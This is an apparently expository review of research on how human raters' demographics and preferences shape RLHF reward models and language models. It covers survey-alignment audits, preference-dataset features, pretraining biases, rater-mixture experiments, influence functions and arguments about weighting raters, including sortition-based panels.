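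A reward model that scores all the possible answers about the same can get a higher match score than one with clear preferences. Its percentages are nearly equal, so it most closely matches groups whose own answers are spread out. It matches groups with strong shared views poorly, which fits the low ranks of people with more extreme politics. Several such models would also rank the groups in the same order without having learned anything about them. Comparing each group with a completely even set of answers would show how much of the ranking this effect explains.

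The ratings are also a doubtful explanation because human raters can't have directly shaped at least one of the seven reward models, Starling, which learned from AI feedback. Elle's evidence that reward models differ greatly from one another is sound, but the order of the groups may reflect how people answer surveys more than whose preferences the models learned.

### Agreement with people's own choices

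In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies that PRISM participants had scored and checked whether nine open reward models ranked them in the same order as the participants did. This avoided converting rewards into percentages. For each trait, they compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement.

| Trait | Gap between best- and worst-matched groups (range over nine reward models) | People in the smallest group |
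|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 points | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points | 43 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points | 20 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points | 95 |

The gaps are widest for the traits with the smallest groups. PRISM has 458 Christians but only 3 Sikhs, 5 Hindus and 6 followers of folk religions, and small groups are more likely to score unusually high or low by chance. With these group sizes, chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest of the ten groups, even if a reward model agreed equally often with every religion. The true figure is higher, because this estimate treats all comparisons as independent and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The smaller religion gaps could therefore be noise. The location gaps are more reliable, and eight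 of the nine reward models showed statistically significant differences by location.

Even a reliable gap is hard to interpret, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so people in Africa and people in Europe judged different replies to different questions. A reward model will agree more often with a group whose pairs usually contain one clearly better reply, or whose members choose more consistently. The results show that reward models predict some groups' choices less accurately than others'. This matters if developers use the models to train products for everyone, but it could happen even if the models didn't favor one group's values.

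Li and colleagues tried to test values more directly. They prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of a particular group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person scored −6.33 on average, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers written as someone from the United States scored −5.30, compared with −6.10 for someone from Latin America or the Caribbean. Because language models wrote all the answers, the lower scores may reflect the groups' opinions or just the way the models imitated them.

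Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because people who label data are unevenly distributed around the world but more evenly balanced by gender. This is plausible, but their audit can't test it because, as they acknowledge, real preference datasets don't record the traits of the people who made each comparison.

### Newer models and European opinion

A larger study compares finished models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times in English and used the most common answer. For each person and question,

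closeness = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

The models' responses were closer to the opinions of people who were richer, more educated, less religious and more interested in politics. They were further from the opinions of Muslims than from those of any other social group.

| Groups compared (closer group first) | Difference in closeness, averaged over ten models |
|---|---|
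| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a question with 11 options, the difference between Protestants and Muslims is about half a point, and the difference between women and men is a tenth of a point. The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of age, education, religion and other traits, which suggests that these traits explain little of the country differences.

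The choice of questions mattered more. On the full list, country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in how close individuals were to a model. On the 21 questions about abstract personal values, it explained much less for most models. The full list also includes questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, which most models refuse to answer or answer in favor of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these questions may explain much of the distance from religious people. A survey with more of them would make that distance look larger, even with the same people and models.

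Unlike Gilens, these researchers didn't single out questions on which groups disagreed. They dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer, most of which concerned controversial topics or specific institutions. The differences might have been larger if the models had answered every question.

Comparisons between the models themselves are less trustworthy, because a model that always picks the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to choose the middle, and they had the two highest overall closeness scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups' habit of giving extreme answers could explain the differences between groups, and found that it didn't explain the main results, although it may contribute to them.

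The European pattern holds for these models on this survey. On education, it is the opposite of Elle's finding that reward models were closest to people with less schooling. The two studies used different models, countries and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that AI training favors the educated.

The pattern was broadly similar for models from companies in the United States, Europe and China. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also found similar patterns across model families when it compared models' answers about what counts as reasonable with people's legal judgments. A strong match with one demographic group on a single question was rare, but small differences in the same direction added up over 25 questions. If each company's raters had steered its models separately, we might expect more variety. The similarity could come from raters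 the companies share through the same vendors, but the companies also train their models on much of the same text.

### What preference datasets reward

If raters passed their opinions to models, those opinions should be visible in their choices between replies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for them in seven datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two replies in a pair, such as one using emojis or refusing the request, and had an AI model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

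| Dataset | Feature of a reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users compare models | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

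Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes these datasets combines conflicting preferences. The reversals don't show that Anthropic's workers and LMArena's users hold different values, because the two groups had different tasks. Anthropic's workers were partly looking for harmful replies, while LMArena's users wanted help with their own requests.

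Raters' choices do not reliably reveal their politics, as the sustainability result shows. Seventy-five percent of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as being on the left or in the center, even though the 34 percent penalty could suggest hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. Someone who wanted travel tips, for instance, might mark down a reply that kept returning to eco-friendly hotels. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize environmental advice even where people want it, which would move the finished model further from its raters' opinions.

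Most of the features in the data also have little to do with survey opinions. Community Alignment raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. The preferences raters could express also depended on the replies they saw. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's replies differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in content.

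These features correlate with people's choices, but people may have chosen a reply for some other reason that tends to accompany the feature. A reward model can learn the correlation either way, so the results still describe what it can learn from the datasets.

### Opinions from before any feedback

Because a reward model starts as a copy of a language model, it may have opinions that didn't come from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recording the reward for every possible one-word answer.

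Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". Even when one developer trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same comparisons, the highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version. The original Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference before any preference training.

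Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a larger dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

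Pretraining can therefore affect a finished model in two ways, through the starting tendencies that the penalty preserves and through the reward model meant to correct them. This is a serious alternative to explanations based on raters. But the experiments concern single words, and Christian and colleagues did not compare the scores with social groups' opinions, so the experiments don't show how much of the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians comes from pretraining.

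The audit by Li and colleagues happens to include two useful pairs of reward models. The models in one pair share a base model but learned from different comparisons, while those in the other learned from the same comparisons but have different base models.

| Pair | Religion gap | Location gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different comparisons | 14.9 and 9.9 points | 8.1 and 5.1 points | 1.9 and 2.7 points |
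| Same comparisons, different base models | 12.7 and 7.8 points | 6.2 and 5.8 points | 1.1 and 4.6 points |

Changing the comparisons made more difference to the location gap, and changing the base model made more difference to the gender gap. Two pairs are too few to generalize from, and the datasets differ in their prompts and replies as well as in who judged them. But the table does show that group gaps don't come from the ratings alone.

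Pretraining only partly explains which groups' opinions models match. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models were less representative than untuned ones, so something after pretraining also changed models' opinions. Possible causes include human ratings, example answers and the developer's own rules.

### What a closeness score leaves out

Closeness scores can mislead even when the survey is good and the groups are large, because social groups mostly agree with one another. If two groups' answers are 0.95 close to each other, their closeness to any model can differ by at most 0.05, because the distances obey the same rule as the sides of a triangle. A model that copied one group's answers exactly would still score 0.95 with the other, which would seem well represented only because it agrees with the first. In PRISM, average priorities for AI answers, such as factuality and creativity,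 were so similar across groups that Li and colleagues counted only correlations above 0.97 as notable.

The second problem is that closeness mixes a model's fixed tendencies (the intercept, in regression terms) with how well it tracks a group (the slope). Suppose everyone in a group answers 2, 3, 3 and 4 to four questions with five options each.

| | Answers | Closeness by the European measure | Slope |
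|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always picks the middle | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Model that follows the group but is always one point higher | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1 |

The first model gets the better score even though its answers are unrelated to the group's opinions. Regressing a model's answers on the group's answers, question by question, would distinguish the two models. Li and colleagues' agreement rates partly avoid this problem because they depend only on which of two replies scores higher.

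A poor match still matters despite both problems. If ten widely used models give answers that are further from Muslims' opinions than from Protestants' on family, religion and politics, they serve Muslims badly on those questions, and Muslims have a reason to object whatever produced the difference. But the same scores could result from Protestants' ratings, from the text that all the companies train on, or from developers' rules about equal rights. Hiring different raters would be an obvious remedy only in the first case.

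## Experiments that change who does the rating

A few researchers have changed whose ratings a model trains on and compared the results. But most trained on one group at a time or used simulated raters, so it is still unclear how real groups fare when their ratings are pooled.

### One model for each group

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. For every participant, the researchers drew answers at random from the same pool of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, and about three people rated each one. In PRISM, by contrast, people in different groups wrote different prompts.

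The groups used the scales differently. After adjustment for other traits, men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants. These are differences in odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. If a White participant has a 50 percent chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a Black participant has a 59 percent chance.

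Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored the trained models' replies.

| Groups compared | Quality measured | Average difference between the groups' models |
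|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Liberals' model 4.9 points higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | White participants' model 4.6 points higher |
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women's model 3.5 points lower |

In their introduction, the researchers give the differences as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points, where a point is a hundredth of the 0-to-1 scale. The differences appeared only in the quality that the raters had scored. Using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's, for example, had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

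More generous ratings from some groups don't explain the direction of these differences. DPO learns only which of two answers has the higher rating, so it would train the same model if everyone in a group added a point to every answer. The groups must have favored different answers, rated them with different consistency, or happened to see different ones. Consistency probably doesn't explain the gap between women and men, because both groups had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for toxicity. This measure of agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, so 0.38 also shows that women disagreed widely among themselves, as did men. For the other groups, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

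Chance is harder to rule out. The sample's 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so each of the two models in that comparison learned from 690 ratings at most. Because all seven pairs of models used the same people's ratings, the margins of error account for differences between models but not for the possibility that another 138 people would have rated differently. A useful control would be to split one group at random, train a model on each half and measure how much the two models differ.

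Ali and colleagues call the higher emotional awareness and lower toxicity scores improvements, but that depends on who judges the replies. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and two human experts agreed with it about 85 percent of the time on 50 replies. But the raters disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware, so a model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and still please Black readers more. New members of each group would have been better judges of whether a model's replies pleased their group.

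The prompts and answers were also unusual. Every prompt concerned gender, and a single model without safety training wrote every answer. The model was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, which gave raters more varied answers than they would normally see. Groups might differ less over ordinary answers about cooking or spreadsheets, and they might differ more over answers about religion.

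### What happens when raters disagree

The same researchers also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they handled disagreement and how many points the scale had.

| How the ratings entered training | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
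| Every rating, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than taking a majority vote, and the five-point scale reduced it by 22 percent more than the two-point scale. The first gap was more than twice as large as the gap between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's.

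Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that developers should keep. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, and an average doesn't show who disagreed. Majority voting seems to lose information about degree. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Requiring unanimity probably failed because raters disagreed on about 85 percent of answers, leaving only about 260 to train on. The two-point version also had less data, because the researchers dropped neutral ratings.

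These results measure the total reduction in toxicity, so they don't show whether keeping disagreement gives any minority more influence. The separately trained models also can't show which group's preferences would prevail if all the ratings were pooled.

### One group's favorite model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues asked what happens when some people choose a model that everyone has to use. Their PRISM dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models from late 2023. Each participant had up to six conversations, split among topics of their choice, topics related to their values, and topics controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The British and American participants roughly matched their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity, so the researchers could use each group as a small stand-in for its country's public.

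In the experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew a panel from one of these national samples and picked the model that its members rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited other people, using the average rating those people gave it and how often they had rated it above the other models they saw. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

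Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the public poorly. A panel of ten supplies at most about 11 opening ratings per model, so luck plays a large part in which model wins. In the United States, the public generally did worse when 100 men chose the model than when 100 people drawn from everyone did. A panel of 100 White people produced higher average satisfaction than a mixed panel of the same size, so a developer who checked only the average would prefer it, even though it left people who weren't White worse off. The average may have been higher because White participants were the majority, so a panel made up only of them identified the majority's favorite more reliably.

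Even when the most popular model was available, Americans usually preferred another one. When they saw it alongside three others chosen at random, they picked it at most 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They would pick it even less often from all 21 models.

This is a counterfactual comparison because the researchers changed only the panel and observed what everyone else would get. But the panels didn't train any models and could choose only among the 21 offered.

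### Changing a group's share of the pool

The closest thing to a test of pooled training appeared in October 2026. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took opinion questions from OpinionQA on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers. They had 200 questions for groups that differed by party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each comparison, they built 11 training sets that mixed the two groups' answers, with the first group's answer rising from 0 to 100 percent of the examples in steps of 10.

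They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets. Every model first learned to imitate the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through DPO, some through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers for beating others sampled from the same model, and some through both. The measure of a model's leaning is

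agreement = matches with the first group's answer / matches with either group's answer

A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with each group equally often. If a group supplies 70 percent of the examples and the model's agreement with it is 0.9, training has amplified the group's lead.

On questions that the training data covered in different words, every model amplified the larger group's lead. Part of this comes from counting only each model's most likely answer. A model that gives one answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent would always count as siding with the first. But the pattern also held when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, it mostly disappeared, and their agreement with a group stayed close to that group's share of the data.

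The order of training also mattered. Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from one that almost always sided with Republicans to one that almost always sided with Democrats, and trained each again on new mixtures of examples from both sides. With more supervised fine-tuning, a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to the middle. With DPO, a balanced mixture left each version close to where it started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach the middle. After some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could restore the balance. A group whose opinions are added late in training may therefore need much more than an equal share of the examples to have an equal effect.

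These simulated groups are much simpler than real ones. Every example from a group gives that group's majority answer, so there is no disagreement within the group, whereas members of the same group in Ali and colleagues' data disagreed widely. The examples are also multiple-choice survey answers, while raters usually judge whole replies, in which a political opinion may matter less than length or tone. The experiment shows how training on a given mixture of opinions affects a model, but not how strongly real raters' choices would express those opinions.

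### Whether influence reaches other topics

Raters judge only a small part of what a model will say, so their influence depends partly on whether it carries over to other answers. Liu and colleagues also tested questions that the training data didn't cover. Models still moved toward the group with the larger share, but less than on covered questions. Most of the movement came as a group's share rose from 30 to 70 percent, and further increases made little difference.

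Opinions can also reach a model that never trained on them directly. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate their opinionated ones on tasks with no opinion questions, and the smaller models still picked up the larger models' leanings. Developers often train small models on a larger model's output, so the people whose ratings shaped the larger model may also influence the smaller ones.

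In a small experiment, two researchers at Stanford University looked for something similar in real ratings and didn't find it. They used PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out those about values or controversies. From these they made four sets of about 600 comparisons, one each from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a copy of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each set, then asked all four models questions from international opinion surveys.

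The models did not reliably match their own raters' countries better than other countries. The American and British models seemed to match their own countries slightly better, and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse, but this would happen even if the ratings had no effect, because all four models were closer to American and British opinion. The raters had only a slight effect on the models' style. For example, the American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. A program telling these two models apart by style was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

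The Stanford result is weak evidence that opinions don't spread from everyday ratings, because 600 comparisons may be too few to change a model's answers about politics. But it fits the other experiments, in which opinions spread when the training signal was strong and one-sided.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining the model without each group in turn would take a lot of computation. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model. Researchers calculate how the model would change if a group's examples counted slightly less, then assume that the change continues at the same rate until the examples count for nothing.

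Groups A and B, who compared answers X and Y, show how this works. The reward model fitted to all 100 comparisons gives X a 41.5 percent chance of winning, so it expects X to win 12.45 of B's 30 comparisons, but X wins only 3. The difference, 9.45, is how hard B's comparisons pull the reward gap toward Y. How far the gap moves under that pull depends on how firmly the whole dataset holds it in place, which is the curvature of the loss:

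estimated change = 9.45 / (100 × 0.415 × 0.585) = 0.39

So the estimate is that removing B would raise X's reward by 0.39 relative to Y's. The actual change is 0.54.

| Group removed | Influence function | One-step Newton estimate | Actual change in reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (30 comparisons) | +0.39 | +0.56 | +0.54 |
| A (70 comparisons) | −0.39 | −1.30 | −1.85 |

The Newton estimate recalculates the curvature without the group's examples, which is more accurate but takes more computation. The influence function gets the direction of each group's effect right but gives both effects the same size. This happens whenever two groups supply all the data and nothing else affects the fit, because the two groups' gradients must cancel when training converges. Influence functions therefore can't show whether men or women influence a model more if everyone in the data is one or the other.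 They are more useful for comparing many small groups.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) checked such estimates by retraining simple statistical models without groups that made up between 0.25 and 25 percent of the data. The estimates usually understated the effects but ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also proved that this pattern isn't guaranteed and built artificial examples in which it didn't hold.

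They then applied the method to individual crowdworkers who had written sentences for MultiNLI, a dataset for training models to recognize whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict the worker's effect on the model's performance. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 of about 393,000 examples, and the researchers retrained the model without those examples to check their estimate of that worker's effect. Workers who improved performance on one genre of text often lowered it on another. These results are an early reason not to treat a person's share of the data as a measure of their influence, although they may not apply to matters of taste, which lack the correct answers that MultiNLI has.

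Reward models are much larger than the models in those tests. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for a reward model with 8 billion parameters by compressing the record of each comparison's effect from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data and reversed some of them to favor longer or more flattering replies. The method scored a reversed comparison as more harmful than an unaltered one about 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

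They also searched the original data for comparisons that seemed to reward length for its own sake. Reviewers thought the rater had picked the wrong reply in 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But the reviewers agreed with the rater in 38 of the suspicious comparisons, so discarding all 100 would have removed many sound choices.

The scores depend on a separate set of comparisons, which the researchers use to define good behavior. To find raters who favored length, Min and colleagues used a set in which the preferred replies were short. A developer could instead use choices made by older people, or by Muslims, and estimate which raters move the model toward or away from those choices. Min and colleagues did not try this with social groups, and they warn that the estimates may become less accurate as models grow. A few rounds of retraining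 would show whether the estimates could be trusted.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would combine Ali and colleagues' real raters with Liu and colleagues' control over the mixture. People from two groups would compare the same pairs of answers, and the researchers would record who made each choice. They would build training sets of equal size from these pairs, varying only whose choices each set included.

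The table gives the results to expect for groups A and B if every comparison counts equally, X and Y start out equally likely, and the penalty strength β is 1.

| Training data | Replies giving X |
|---|---|
| All comparisons from A | 55% |
| 10% from B | 50.5% |
| 30% from B | 41.5% |
| 50% from B | 32.5% |
| 30% from B, with B's choices reversed | 65.5% |
| 30% from B, with B's choices replaced by A's on the same pairs | 55% |

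Varying the share would show whether B's influence grows steadily or levels off, as it did on Liu and colleagues' uncovered questions. Reversing B's choices would show B's potential influence, and replacing them with A's would show its actual influence. A further control would replace the choices of B's raters with those of other members of B. If that changed the model as much as using A's choices did, the effect would come from differences between individual raters rather than between the groups.

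Each version would need repeated training runs, and several samples of raters so that a few unusual people couldn't decide the result. The researchers would also test the models on prompts that nobody had rated, and new members of both groups would judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

The main obstacle is a lack of data, not computing power. Computing power was sufficient for Liu and colleagues to study mixtures, groups, models and training sequences that make 495 combinations. The existing data is harder to reuse. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so one person's choices can't replace another's. In Ali and colleagues' study, only about a third of the answers would have had a Black rater by chance. Collecting five choices from each of two groups on 2,000 pairs would take 20,000 comparisons. At $1 to $10 each, roughly the price of a human rating in Lambert's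 textbook, the total would be $20,000 to $200,000.

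## Whether influence should be equal, and how it can be changed

Whether unequal influence is a fault depends on why the developer asked people to rate answers. A pharmacist's rating should probably count for more than a stranger's on the dose of a medicine, but it is much harder to say why one citizen's should count for more than another's on abortion. Even a perfect measurement of each group's influence would therefore not show whether the inequality was unfair.

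### What raters are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three possible roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority of their own.

If raters only extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, unequal influence among raters isn't a flaw. The best rater is then whoever most often chooses as the designers would, and Coyne expects a pool selected this way to resemble the designers. OpenAI's researchers described the raters' role in InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgment, and screened raters for agreement with themselves. People can still object to the designers' power, but hiring a more varied group to imitate the designers wouldn't reduce it.

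If raters supply evidence about a fact, their influence should depend on how reliable they are. When the fact is whether an answer causes harm, a varied pool helps because people in different positions notice different harms, but the pool needn't match the population. If the evidence concerns a community's standards, the pool should match the community, as in an opinion poll. Coyne adds that leaving a group out of such a pool wrongs its members.

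Authority is the most demanding role for raters. A lone crowdworker has no right to decide how a model treats everyone else. Coyne argues that a group of raters could gain that right if it represented the public, preferably through random selection, and if the developer agreed to follow its decisions. Because the group's right to decide would rest only on representing others, giving some members more weight would need a special justification.

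| Question | Raters' role | When unequal influence is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | When less reliable raters outweigh more reliable ones |
| Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a song? | Evidence about a community's standards | When the pooled ratings misrepresent the community |
| Should the model take a side on abortion? | Authority | When some people's ratings count for more without a reason the others could accept |

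The first two cases follow Coyne's examples. For the third, Coyne asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, but abortion is a clearer test because no fact settles it.

The slur is harder to classify than the table suggests. If it insults 5 percent of the population, a perfectly representative poll gives those people 5 percent of the weight. That is the right weight for finding out what most people consider offensive, but not for measuring how much the word hurts the people it targets.

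Coyne leaves matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, mostly to developers, because they own the product. Much of the disagreement among raters is about length, format and tone, so on this view much of the unequal influence is harmless. But a developer can't screen raters for agreement with its staff and then present the result as the public's decision. Coyne warns that such a claim can seem to shift responsibility for harm away from a company that kept control.

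### Equal votes, higher stakes and expertise

The best argument for equal weight is that raters make decisions for people who never agreed to them. Giving some raters extra weight requires a reason the others could accept, and on contested moral questions the others will usually dispute it. Equal weight is the obvious default when people disagree about who deserves more.

Equal weight offers little to a minority that always loses. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences is unfair because the objective puts minority groups at a disadvantage before anyone uses the model. Coyne's discussion of majority rule suggests a partial reply. People have more reason to accept defeat when they vote on many issues and can expect to be in the majority on some of them. Training covers thousands of behaviors, so most people will win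 often. But a group that loses on nearly all the behaviors it cares about doesn't have this reason to accept defeat.

Giving everyone an equal vote also ignores how much each person has at stake. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that answers each request the way a randomly chosen person would. It proves that this rule can lose almost all the achievable benefit when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way.

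In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that marginalized people can often see problems that others miss. In their example, primatologists credited male animals with shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the females until more women entered the field. They suggest that developers slightly over-represent marginalized groups and measure how much the model changes.

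It is hard to decide who is most affected. On abortion, women who might need one have an obvious claim, but opponents will say that the fetus has the most at stake and that they speak for it. If raters got more weight for saying they felt strongly, they would also have a reason to exaggerate. A developer can avoid this exaggeration by tying extra weight to something it can check beforehand, such as whether a rater has the disability that a question concerns. This could work for questions about disability or slurs, but not for abortion, where people disagree about whose stake counts.

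The case for giving experts more influence is strongest on questions of fact. If 101 people vote independently on whether a dose is safe, and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If a misleading question lowers each person's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. When errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A pharmacist who is right 95 percent of the time should therefore count about as much as seven people who are right 60 percent of the time.

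But medical answers also involve values. A pharmacist knows which dose is dangerous, but has no special authority on whether a model should tell an adult that dose or insist on a doctor's visit. Coyne proposes separating the two questions and collecting different ratings for each, so that pharmacists judge accuracy and a representative panel judges how cautious to be. The developer still has to decide how much each set of ratings counts, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of who should decide.

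### Counting each rater once

The simplest change is to stop giving people more influence for rating more answers. The developer averages the loss over each rater's own comparisons, then averages over raters:

loss = (1 / number of raters) × sum over raters of (total loss on a rater's comparisons / number of that rater's comparisons)

In the earlier example of ten raters, two full-time raters preferred the brisk reply and the other eight preferred the warm one. Each full-time rater submitted 16 times as many comparisons as each of the others, so pooling gave the brisk reply 80 percent support. Counting each rater once lowers its support to 20 percent, and its reward goes from 1.4 points above the warm reply's to 1.4 points below.

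The new weights make the estimate noisier. Each comparison from an occasional rater now counts 16 times as much as one from a full-time rater, and the 1,000 comparisons together carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. A careless person who rates a few answers also gains influence. The method doesn't require anyone to define groups, but it doesn't change which raters the developer chose, so if 70 percent of the raters are men, men still have 70 percent of the weight.

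### Drawing a representative panel

Citizens' assemblies deal with unrepresentative volunteers by sortition, choosing members by lottery, usually within quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to the PRISM raters, with US adults as the target population.

They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each category to differ from its target by a tenth. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 raters. An algorithm then created a lottery over the possible panels. It made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

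In the version they call the hard panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons:

hard-panel loss = (1/145) × sum over panel members of (average loss on the member's comparisons)

The soft panel keeps everyone and weights them by their chance of selection:

soft-panel loss = (1/145) × sum over all raters of (chance of selection × average loss on the rater's comparisons)

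If a rater has a 20 percent chance of joining the panel, the hard version counts their average loss in full in a fifth of draws, while the soft version always counts it at one-fifth weight. The soft-panel loss therefore equals the average of the hard-panel loss over all draws.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them against a 75-clause constitution that Anthropic had obtained from about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times. A model earned 4 points for first place and none for last.

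| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US sample, unweighted | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Both panels also count each rater once before applying any other weight, and no version of the training made that change alone. The soft panel therefore differs from the unweighted pool in both ways, and its answers won only 52 percent of the contests between them.

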